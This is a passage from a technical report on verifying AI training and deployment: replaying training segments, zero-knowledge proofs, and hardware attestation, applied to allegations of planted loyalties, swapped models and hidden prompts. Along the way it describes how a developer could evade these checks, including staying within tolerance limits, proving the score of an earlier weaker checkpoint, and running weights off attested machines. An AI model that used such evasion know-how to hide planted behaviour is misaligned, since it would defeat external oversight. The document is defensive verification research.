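A verifier who replays a training segment on ordinary hardware has to decide how far the result may differ from the recorded one. Honest developers will fail the check if the limit is too strict, but a dishonest developer can hide a change within a limit that is too loose.

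Exact reproducibility removes this choice. If an honest replay gives the same weights down to the last bit, the verifier only has to compare two hashes. One extra document in a segment would almost certainly change the hash, so if the verifier replays the right segment, adding 250 documents would be as easy to detect as adding 250 million.

### Replay on different chips

Early work tried to make a developer and a verifier get the same result on different chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed most of the differences by computing with more precision than needed and then rounding. Occasionally a value lay so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounded it up and another rounded it down, so the developer recorded the direction for such values and the verifier copied it. This method replicated training exactly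 across three types of Nvidia GPU for a version of GPT-2 and for an image classifier with 23 million parameters.

They also described an efficient way to locate a disagreement. The developer and the verifier each put the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, the two parties compare the branches below, follow the earliest one that differs, and repeat until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 100,000 checkpoints this takes about 17 comparisons, and a court's expert would then have to rerun only one segment. However, the verifier must first repeat the entire training run, and the rounding records take up a lot of storage.

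Badash and colleagues worked out how the matrix-multiplication circuits in several Nvidia chips add and round, then imitated those circuits on an ordinary processor, without changing the developer's software. The imitation matched the real chips on all of 100,000 random small multiplications. But it is very slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on a laptop-class processor, while an H100 at peak speed would need about 0.14 milliseconds for the 16-bit version. The imitation also doesn't yet cover a complete model. For now, it is more useful for checking a few disputed calculations than for replaying a segment.

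In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) allow for small differences in results by measuring in advance how large they normally are. They ran honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and compared the gradients, the changes that training calculates for each parameter. A verifier rejects a segment if its gradients differ by more than three times the range from the honest runs.

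In tests on models with up to 4 billion parameters, this check caught every deviation in the segments the verifier replayed, including a change to a single input token. The tests also included a simulated attacker who knew the check's limits and made the largest change that stayed within them. This attacker changed 86% of the targeted predictions of a language model when there was no check, and none when the limits applied. With an older test that compares weights instead of gradients, the attacker succeeded every time when segments were 2,000 steps long.

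The choice of what to compare matters, but the attacks aimed to change single predictions, so the results are weak evidence about a loyalty that affects whole conversations. Su and colleagues also warn that limits from one setup may not hold after large changes to the model or hardware. They exclude attacks on the optimizer's state, the running averages that help determine each step. Exact replay would catch those attacks too, if the hashes covered that state.

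### The price of exactness

Deterministic training gives the same result every time on the same setup. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from reproducibility, where different kinds of hardware also give identical results. The overhead depends heavily on which one the verifier needs.

Frontier developers already have their own reasons to want deterministic training, such as finding bugs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its model, describes deterministic software for the whole training process with "minimal performance overhead", but gives no figure. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites an earlier attempt to fix the order of additions when running models, which slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. *DASH* (2026) found that determinism can reduce throughput by up to 37.9% in attention, the operation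 by which a model relates the tokens in a text to each other.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents software meant to give identical results even when the number of chips or the manufacturer changes. It uses a 4-bit number format, in which the chip's ordinary addition is often already exact. The software checks when this is the case and recomputes the other results exactly. In a 200-step test with an 8-billion-parameter model, training on AMD and Nvidia chips gave identical weights.

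| Method | What gives identical results | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software (figure from Rhyner and colleagues) | Repeated runs on the same setup | 2% more time |
| Deterministic attention (*DASH*) | Repeated runs of this one operation | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | Repeated runs, different numbers of chips, AMD and Nvidia | 11.8–60.5% more time per step with larger inputs |
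| RepOps (Donaghy and colleagues) | Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times the runtime (figure from Rhyner and colleagues) |

If the computing for a training run normally costs $100 million, a 2% overhead adds $2 million, and running 5.2 times as long adds $420 million. Few developers would accept the larger increase for a frontier model. CertiSum's overhead is between these two, and with larger inputs it was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. A developer moving from 16-bit to 4-bit training could get exact results and still save time, though less than with normal 4-bit software.

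The 2% option gives identical results only if the verifier uses the same type of chip, in the same number and arrangement. To replay a segment from a run on 20,000 chips, the verifier might have to borrow the developer's cluster, and would then need assurance that the cluster repeats the calculation rather than returning the recorded answer. Software like CertiSum, which gives the same result with a different number of chips, would let the verifier replay the segment on a smaller cluster of its own, taking longer.

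Replaying reinforcement learning also requires the model's answers to be reproducible, which slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the slowdown from deterministic answers fell from about 61.5% in the first version to about 34% after improvements by engineers at SGLang, a project that makes software for running models. With another project, slime, they then made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. This closes much of the technical gap in the 2023 protocol, though developers would notice the slowdown.

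Donaghy and colleagues, at the computing company Gensyn, have gone furthest in practice. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published its data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. They fixed the order of the data and of every addition, regardless of the number of machines, so that anyone can replay a single step on a home computer and check it against the published record. No one can repeat the whole run on a home computer, so they rely on many volunteers to check different steps. A company that keeps its data secret couldn't use volunteers and would have to appoint a verifier with enough computing power and permission to see the data.

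### Forged transcripts

A false transcript could still pass the tests. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews schemes in which a company uses its training record to prove that it owns a model. Chang and colleagues found that the schemes relied on intuition and experiments, without a clear account of which attacks they could resist. Other researchers had already forged records that pass the schemes based on retraining. Chang and colleagues then defeated a newer type, which checks only statistical patterns in the checkpoints.

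They propose trying to reconstruct realistic training data from the checkpoints and the training method, which should be possible for an honest record but yield poor data for a forged one. In their experiments, this test resisted the attacks that had defeated earlier schemes. However, the claimant whose record yields the best data wins, so the test suits a dispute between two companies better than an allegation against one.

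The attacker in these studies is a thief who has only the finished weights. A developer hiding a loyalty is in a stronger position, since it ran the real training and has the real checkpoints. Early commitments remove much of this advantage. If outside witnesses receive a hash of every checkpoint as soon as the developer saves it, the developer can't change the history later to answer a particular accusation. It would have to prepare the whole false history during training, and every segment would have to pass replay.

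Exact replay makes it very difficult for a developer to leave training out of its record. A developer that omits its final round of fine-tuning fails the check before the verifier replays anything, because the last recorded checkpoint doesn't match the weights that customers use.

### Sampling, and what a tip is worth

Suppose a developer secretly added data in ten of the 100,000 segments in its transcript. When the verifier replays each segment from its recorded starting weights, only those ten fail. Later segments start from weights affected by the added data, but they still reproduce their recorded results because the replay starts from those same weights.

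If the verifier replays $s$ of $N$ segments at random and $k$ are tainted, the probability of catching at least one is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{N}\right)^k.$$

With $N = 100{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $s = 1{,}000$, this is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. The verifier would have to replay about 20,600 segments to reach 90%.

Now suppose an employee remembers that the developer trained on the data during one particular week, which covers 200 segments, including all ten tainted ones. If replay is exact and the transcript is complete, the verifier is certain to catch the developer by replaying those 200, which takes a fifth of the computing that the random search does. If the developer ran the tainted job outside the transcript, only an account of all its computing could reveal the job.

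For the model in the section on registration, which needs $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a verifier with 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would take about 15 minutes to replay each segment.

| What the verifier replays | Chance of catching at least one tainted segment | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 segments at random | 9.6% | 10.5 days |
| 20,600 segments at random | 90% | 7 months |
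| 50 at random from the employee's 200 | 95% | 13 hours |
| All 200 | 100% | 2 days |

A verifier who stops at the first failure would usually finish sooner, after an average of about 18 replays with the tip, compared with about 9,100 without it. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, replaying all 200 segments would cost about $100,000.

The tip can also help an innocent developer. If all 200 segments match, the developer has shown within days that the employee's specific charge is wrong. The employee could then name a different week, but each change would make the allegation less believable.

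Poor guidance about where to look for tampering can make a search slower than checking steps at random. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) searched recorded fine-tuning runs for tampering by concentrating on steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. When the tampering involved the learning rate, 9 of 15 altered steps showed such changes, and the guided search took 49% or 67% less time than a random one, depending on the setting. When the provider had skipped steps, only 1 of 15 did. In a case where none did, the guided search took 38% longer than a random one.

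Those clues come from the provider's own records, which it could alter to look normal. An employee's memory is independent of the records but may be wrong, so the verifier should reserve some of its checks for randomly chosen segments. These also protect the employee. If the verifier requests only the 200 segments from one week, the developer can guess who was working on the model then. Adding 800 segments from other weeks would hide this fairly well, but replaying them all would take as much computation as the original search.

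Xia and colleagues have the provider seal its records before a public source of random numbers determines which steps the auditor will check. If the provider knew the selection beforehand, it could tamper only with the steps that wouldn't be checked.

### What the verifier must see and the developer must store

To replay a segment, the verifier needs the segment's data in the right order, the code and settings, the software versions, the type and arrangement of the chips, and the complete state of the run at the start. Besides the weights, Xia and colleagues list the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule and in the data, and the state of the random-number generator. If any of these is missing, an honest replay can give the wrong result.

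Replaying training reveals valuable trade secrets to the verifier. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes at first, then supply the data and weights on a secure cluster during the check. Replaying only a sample of segments limits the exposure further, since the verifier doesn't have to open the rest. The verifier still sees real data and weights for the segments it replays, and only a zero-knowledge proof could avoid that.

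Storage is the largest practical burden for a big model. Each checkpoint of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.8 TB if it stores every weight, and two running averages per weight, as 32-bit numbers. Saving all 100,000 checkpoints would require 480,000 TB, whereas 15 trillion tokens of training text take up only about 60 TB.

The developer could save every hundredth checkpoint and keep only hashes of the others, which would reduce the total to 4,800 TB. Su and colleagues measured a similar reduction on a much smaller scale. For a simulated run of a million steps that changed 25 million parameters, saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. When the verifier's committee replayed 5% of the run, the whole scheme added 14.3% to the training computation.

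Saving fewer checkpoints makes random checks weaker. If only every 100th checkpoint is saved, the verifier has to replay from the last saved one to reach a segment in the middle of a block, so it makes sense to check whole blocks of 100 segments. Replaying ten random blocks takes as much compute as replaying 1,000 random segments, but if all ten tainted segments lie in one block, the chance of finding any of them falls from 9.6% to 1%. Saving fewer checkpoints barely affects a check based on a tip about one week, because the verifier has to replay at most 99 extra segments to reach the start of that week.

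To check the planted-loyalty allegation, the verifier might be able to replay all of the fine-tuning instead of a sample. Fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model on a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each takes about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, which the same 1,000 chips could repeat in less than two hours. The developer would then have an exact account of that whole stage. Large reinforcement learning runs take far longer, so the verifier would still need to sample them.

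Even a perfect replay shows only that the declared data and code produced the weights. Xia and colleagues explicitly treat harmful data that the provider declared as out of scope. Mislabelled conversations that train loyalty would therefore pass, as would a reward program that gives extra points for praising the chief executive. Someone still has to read the data and code, though an employee who can identify the problematic file would save them most of that work.

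## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and model use

A verifier who replays part of a training run sees the data, code and weights for that part, which a developer may refuse to show anyone. A zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier check the calculation without seeing them. The developer does extra calculations to produce a file showing that it did the original calculation as stated, and the verifier checks that file.

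### A proof about four secret numbers

Suppose a tiny model has four secret weights, in a matrix $W$. It multiplies them by a public input $x$ to get a public output $y$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = Wx = \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 27 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The developer has already published a commitment to each row of $W$ and now claims that the committed weights turn $(3, 5)$ into $(11, 27)$.

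1. The verifier waits until the developer has stated $y$, then picks two random numbers, say 7 and 2.
2. The verifier combines the two outputs: $7 \times 11 + 2 \times 27 = 131$.
3. The same combination of the rows of $W$ is $7 \times (2, 1) + 2 \times (4, 3) = (22, 13)$. If the claim is true, multiplying this row by $x$ must also give 131, and it does: $22 \times 3 + 13 \times 5 = 131$.

If the developer had claimed $(11, 28)$, the second step would have given 133 and the check would have failed. A false claim passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error. Real systems choose these numbers from such a large range that this practically never happens.

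Sending the row $(22, 13)$ would reveal something about $W$, so the developer keeps it hidden. It replaces the ordinary hashes with commitments that the verifier can add together and multiply by numbers. The verifier multiplies the commitments to the two rows by 7 and 2 and adds the results, which gives a commitment to $(22, 13)$. The developer then proves that the hidden row gives 131 when multiplied by $x$.

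The verifier learns $x$, $y$ and the fact that the committed weights connect them. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing beyond this. The output itself still reveals something about the weights, and in this example a second query with a different input would let the verifier work out all four. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, warn that people in cryptocurrency often apply the term to proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge. A developer with trade secrets to protect should check that a proof is actually zero-knowledge.

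A real model has many layers, so the developer also commits to the intermediate results. The proof works backwards, turning a claim about each layer's output into claims about its input and weights, until it reaches the model's input text. For steps that aren't additions or multiplications, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

### Three different statements

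People describe several kinds of proof as "verifying a model", but they establish different things.

| Statement proved | Allegation it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This model produced this output | Swapped model, hidden prompt | How the developer trained the model |
| This update step used this data | Planted loyalty | Whether the data is harmless, and whether other steps followed |
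| This checkpoint reaches this score | Claims about how capable a model is | How the developer trained it, and whether anyone uses it |

A proof about an output works well for checking the swapped-model allegation. The outside experts keep the commitment to the weights they tested. When a customer brings an answer, the developer has to prove that those weights produce it from the customer's question. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the developer must also have committed to the random numbers. The proof could also cover the system prompt, showing that the committed text followed by the user's message leads to this answer, which a server's signed receipt can't establish.

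It matters who tested the committed weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), describes an attack in which a provider keeps the size and layout of a large model but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller one, and the proof is still valid. If the experts evaluated exactly those weights, they would presumably have noticed the poor performance.

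A zero-knowledge proof of an update step can show that a hidden file of conversations produced the new weights, but the verifier cannot tell from the proof whether the file contains, for example, praise for the chief executive. Someone outside the company still has to read the file, or the developer has to prove something about its contents.

### What a proof costs

According to the survey, the system zkLLM takes 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds per token. Another system, VeriLoRA, proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running it. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less.

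Xia and colleagues also ran some of these systems and got slower results. Proving a fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model took between 5,000 and 11,000 times as long as running the step, and verifying the proof took 12 to 40 seconds. In one modified version of zkLLM's code, a proof still passed after someone changed the weights, because the software didn't tie the weights' values to the claim. A court's expert would therefore need to examine the proof software as well as the proof.

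The company Attestable reports that its system proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. This is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, even though the model is larger. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable called the results alpha, and that as of 12 August it had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the test. The figure is therefore hard to rely on in a dispute.

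Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving takes so much longer than computing:

- AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic on short numbers. Most proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers up to about 256 bits long, which takes many more operations.
- The proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one low-rank fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 TB of memory in total, although it handles one layer at a time.
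- The developer must commit to this data and later prove facts about the committed values. With one common method, doing so for about 1.1 GB of data took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.
- The data may not fit on the chip, so the system has to move it in and out. One fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed 45 GB, too much for a 40 GB chip, but finished on an 80 GB one.

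No single cause of slow proving dominates in every system, so speeding up one part may not help much. One project made a central part of the proof about eight times faster, but this made the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. A more promising approach seems to be for the developer to compute commitments to unchanging weights once and reuse them in many proofs.

A proof might already be affordable for the planted-loyalty allegation. The 60,000 conversations that Lamerton and Roger used would come to about 60 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each, or about 29,000 steps of 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues needed 327 seconds to prove such a step for a 13-billion-parameter model, so the full proof would take one A100 about 111 days. If the developer had saved the add-on after each step, it could prove the steps in parallel, and 111 chips would finish in about a day. At $2 per chip-hour, the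 proof would cost about $5,300. But frontier models are much larger, and these systems don't yet cover fine-tuning that changes all the weights.

### A design for frontier pre-training

Most of these systems prove calculations on a rounded, whole-number copy of the model. That may be good enough for checking an answer, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that it isn't good enough for training, where the point is to check the operations the chips actually performed. Their June 2026 design works as follows.

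1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash covering the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The verifier picks random items from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them.
2. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of numbers in each layer at every step. Network taps separately record fingerprints of the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
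3. Once the developer can no longer change these commitments, the verifier chooses a random step, a part of the model and some individual numbers to check.
4. The developer reruns that step from saved weights. It then proves that the hidden numbers match the commitments and follow from the declared operation.

To check the chip's own rounding, the proof splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then tests whether the chip multiplied, added and rounded them according to the standard rules. This takes about 90 elementary constraints per multiplication and addition. Checking every operation in a training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would be impractical, so the verifier samples 4,605 entries from each large matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about $0.99^{4605}$, or $10^{-20}$. The check is more likely to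 miss errors that affect a smaller share of entries.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the following costs for a model of that size.

| Challenge | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| A complete training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

They suggest a mix of about 10,600 challenges, mostly cheap ones, for a total of $326,000, or about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. They estimate that training itself would have 2–10% overhead, mainly because the run has to be deterministic. The overhead estimate is based on measurements with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The other figures are largely calculated, and they acknowledge that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

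They also estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until the middle of 2029. The riskiest step is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of training that works out how each weight should change. Nobody had yet produced one for a complete language model using the chips' own arithmetic. Their first target is only a million parameters, and they say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Chip errors are another problem, because a dishonest developer might disguise tampering as one of the hundreds of silent errors they expect in a run of this size.

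The design protects more secrets than earlier proposals. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, but here the verifier sees only a hash of it. The developer can also commit to a maximum amount of computing and prove at each sampled step that the running total is below it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of checking such a limit at $15,000–25,000. The design would give a regulator good evidence that a registered run matched its entry, but it wouldn't rule out a separate, unregistered run.

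### Loyalties planted after pre-training

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks.

Proofs of pre-training cannot settle the planted-loyalty allegation, because a developer can add the loyalty later. Suppose the developer proves every step of pre-training, then trains the model the following month to favour the chief executive. The proofs remain valid because they describe a checkpoint from before the loyalty existed. They still give the verifier a trustworthy starting point, which narrows the dispute to what happened between that checkpoint and the deployed weights.

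Supervised fine-tuning of a dense model uses much the same operations as pre-training, so extending the proofs to it looks feasible. Reinforcement learning is harder because the developer would have to commit to the random numbers used to generate each of the model's answers, and to the program that scored the answers. If another model gave the scores, the developer would also have to prove how that model was trained, since someone could have made it loyal first.

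Someone could also plant a loyalty during pre-training by adding undeclared documents. If a developer trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, the design detects this with probability $1 - \alpha^{-Q}$ after $Q$ random checks of the input data. Seven checks are enough to detect a doubling with 99% probability. But detecting 250 undeclared documents of 1,000 tokens each among 15 trillion tokens with the same probability would take about 276 million checks.

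The proof also does not show that the declared data was harmless. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose running a public classifier on a random sample of the data inside the proof, to show that the share it flags is below a limit. A classifier might recognise open praise of the chief executive, but it would do worse with data designed to look innocent. A small file of harmful data could also stay under the limit.

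### Proving a score on text the verifier chooses

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system from October, avoids the computation needed to prove training by proving only how well the finished model performs. The verifier first decides what to measure, usually the loss. The developer then commits to the weights before the verifier chooses the test text, which prevents the developer from training the model on that text after seeing it. Finally, the developer runs the model on the text and proves the resulting score.

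Because the proof covers one pass over the text, the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long training took. Liang and colleagues report that a proof for 512 tokens takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. They got these totals by adding the times for separate operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof for a real model might take longer. The proof uses a whole-number copy of the weights, and the verifier must know the model's architecture.

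A system like this could help with OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's November 2026 proposal that AI companies agree on limits tied to perplexity (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It equals $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss per token, and lower is better. A week after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

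OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1) when models began solving open mathematical problems. Neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that each company uses its own code, so the companies' scores aren't comparable.

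zkLLMPoT offers a fairly good answer to both problems. An outside verifier could write or collect fresh code, wait for every company to commit to its weights, and then give them all the same test. The companies would prove their scores without handing over the weights. At the speed reported for the 13-billion-parameter model, a test of a million tokens would take one A100 about three days. Companies would still have to agree on how to compare models that divide text into tokens differently.

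Liang and colleagues worry about a company that exaggerates its model's ability, for example by advertising a strong model and supplying a weaker one. But under a limit, the company would want its model to look worse. It could commit to an earlier checkpoint, honestly prove that checkpoint's score, and privately use the better one. It could also multiply the weights of the last layer by a constant, which can raise the loss without changing which token the model ranks first.

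To prevent this, the verifier needs to link the committed checkpoint to the company's later training and model use. The verifier could use proofs about outputs and update steps to check that answers given to customers come from the committed weights or from declared further training of them. These checks would miss a stronger model that never leaves the company, and finding one would require an account of the company's computing.

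Even a truthfully reported score for the right checkpoint would miss later gains in capability. The Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which share a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. The difference comes from training after pre-training. Kaplan warned that companies facing a limit on pre-training would turn to more reinforcement learning, which the June design leaves out.

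A proved score might be more useful for the planted-loyalty allegation. It would let the verifier compare the model's loss on leaked loyalty conversations with its loss on similar new ones, as in the section on replay, without the developer revealing the weights. For 100 conversations of each kind, at 512 tokens each, one A100 would take about seven hours to produce the proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model. The verifier would still need to know that the committed weights are the ones in service.

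### Whether sampling makes proofs affordable

Proofs of model use are arguably practical even with a millionfold computing overhead, though many people dismiss them because they take so much computing. The argument is that the verifier needs proofs for only a tiny random sample of the work. Suppose the developer commits to all its model's outputs and sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs. If proving a token takes a million times as much computing as producing it, the developer can prove one token in a billion. On average, the verifier would then catch one false token for roughly every billion the developer produces.

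But a token depends on everything before it. To prove the last word of a long conversation from the beginning, the developer has to prove the model's work on the whole conversation. With 10,000 tokens of context, the computation needed rises by about another factor of 10,000, so the same budget covers only one token in ten trillion.

Some newer systems prove a whole sequence at once, which avoids repeating the earlier work for every new token. This helps a lot when only a few words in each answer are false, but makes little difference when the whole answer is false, because using 0.1% of the computing for proofs still covers only one 10,000-token sequence in a billion. It may be better for the developer to commit to the model's intermediate results as the model runs. A proof could then start from the committed results for earlier tokens, which other random checks would test. Xia and colleagues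 list "commit first, prove later" as an open problem, partly because nobody yet knows how far the overhead of constant commitments can be reduced.

The argument therefore seems right in principle for misconduct on a huge scale, such as a secret training run disguised as chatbot traffic. It doesn't help with the internal-misuse allegation, because if an executive held three forbidden sessions, a sample of one session in a billion would almost certainly miss them.

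To check an allegation that the developer swapped models, the verifier can sample from answers that customers have saved rather than from all the developer's traffic. If 1% of those answers came from a different model, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At zkLLM's published time for a 2,048-token pass, a single A100 would take about 67 hours to prove 300 answers from a 13-billion-parameter model.

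## Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a description of the software it has loaded, and outsiders check the signature. Signing takes well under a second, far less time than a developer needs to produce a zero-knowledge proof, because nobody checks the model's calculations. The verifier instead trusts the chip and the company that made it.

### From the maker's key to the verifier's check

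Attestation is usually used with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs code its operator cannot read or alter. On recent server processors from Intel and AMD, the sealed area can hold a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so developers can run ordinary software in it. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator never gets.

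1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the keys that the chip will use to sign statements.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software and adds the hash to a running total, $m_k = H(m_{k-1}, H(\text{component}_k))$. The final value is the measurement. As in a hash chain, changing any component changes it.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
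4. The chip returns $\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(m, \text{nonce})$, where $sk$ is its secret signing key. It also reports its firmware version, since some versions have known flaws. The nonce stops the operator from sending an old statement again.
5. The verifier checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the manufacturer, and compares the measurement with the expected value.

To get the expected value, someone has to build the program from its source code and hash the result. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always gives exactly the same program. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reports that reproducible builds are not yet normal practice. If the developer supplies the expected value instead, the verifier learns only that the developer is running the program it named, not what that program does.

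AI chips need a further step because they are separate devices with their own memory and keys. The virtual machine obtains a signed report from the AI chip, sets up an encrypted link to it, and can pass the chip's report to the verifier along with its own.

A valid statement shows that a genuine chip, with certain firmware, loaded exactly this code, but not that the code is harmless. If the program contains a line that adds praise of the chief executive to every prompt, the measurement will cover that line, and the verifier will notice it only by reading the source.

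The statement also describes the software at startup. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, point out that a program can pass this check and load unauthorised code afterwards. Their draft, from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, proposes repeating the checks at regular intervals and monitoring the running programs. They warn that file measurements may still miss code that a program fetches or generates as it runs, which is common in AI software written in Python.

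The statement also does not rule out that another chip ran something else. The operator can even start a second virtual machine with different software on the same processor, and neither machine can inspect the other. Ruling out other runs requires an account of all the developer's computing.

### Testing the swapped-model allegation

Suppose outside experts recorded the hash of the weights they evaluated, and an employee later alleges that some customers are getting a cheaper model. The basic attestation statement can't confirm or refute the allegation, because it covers only what was measured during startup, and servers usually load the weights afterward.

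Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private AI services, builds a Merkle tree over the weights and puts its root in the configuration that the chip measures. The operating system then checks everything it reads from the weights file against that root. Spina and colleagues suggest encrypting the weights so that decryption fails if anyone has changed them. This avoids hashing a file of 100 GB or more before the service starts.

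These methods tie a model to a machine. To tie it to a particular answer, Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, have software inside the sealed area sign a record after each answer:

$$\sigma_{\text{answer}} = \text{Sign}\big(H(\text{system prompt},\ \sigma_{\text{input}},\ \sigma_{\text{model}},\ \text{output}),\ \text{nonce}\big).$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is a signed hash of the weights and $\sigma_{\text{input}}$ is a signed hash of the customer's question. A customer's software, or a verifier to whom the customer gives the record, would then check five things:

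1. The signature leads back to a genuine chip running the expected serving software.
2. The nonce is the one the customer sent.
3. The hashes of the question and answer match the texts the customer has.
4. The hash of the weights matches the one the experts recorded.
5. The system prompt matches a version that the developer has committed to.

If only the fourth check fails, the customer has a signed record of a different model, which confirms the allegation within seconds. If all five succeed, the developer has cleared itself for that answer but not for answers to other customers. To do that, it would need customers' software to reject any answer without a valid record, much as browsers reject certificates that lack log receipts. The developer might also send one customer to a machine with altered software. Gloria Z recommends publishing every software release in a public log, so that everyone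 could see a version made for one person.

A mismatch could have an innocent explanation. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which changes the hash. The experts should therefore evaluate the compressed version that customers will use. Hashing the weights before compression would avoid the mismatch, but then two models that behave quite differently could share a hash.

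The measurement also has to cover every setting that affects the answers, including the options an engineer types when starting the program. Tinfoil mentions that providers might reduce the amount of text a model can consider when traffic is heavy, which would leave the weights unchanged. Gloria Z reports that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service, it emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities.

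The fifth check would probably have exposed the wrong instructions in Grok's prompt in July 2025, because their hash would have matched no published version. A receipt from an ordinary server gives less assurance. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed receipts on programming interfaces, states that these receipts don't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt, and that a malicious issuer can sign a false record. With attestation, the operator can't change the software that makes the record without changing the measurement.

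Duddu and He tested their system with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on one H100. A busy chatbot would need to limit the work of producing signed records, and their system does this in three ways. The software hashes the weights once at startup instead of for every question. The chip certifies a temporary key once, and that key signs the later records. A Merkle tree lets one signature cover answers to many customers, each of whom sees only their own branch.

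Customers and verifiers see only a hash of the weights, so the model stays secret. The serving software is harder to protect because it may contain trade secrets, and someone outside the company has to read it. The developer could let one independent expert inspect the source in confidence and sign the resulting measurement. The expert would have to repeat this for each release, and frontier developers change their software often.

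Attestation could also strengthen the logs needed to check the allegation of internal misuse. If the measured software writes a log entry before it releases an answer, an administrator can't secretly install a version that skips the chief executive's sessions. But an executive could still have someone copy the weights to a machine without that software.

To prevent this, the developer could keep the weights encrypted and have the decryption key released only to machines that pass attestation. In the commercial designs Gloria Z describes, the model's provider decides whether to release the key. Here the provider is the company under suspicion, so an outside party would have to control the key, and no unencrypted copy of the weights could be left over from training.

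### What is in service

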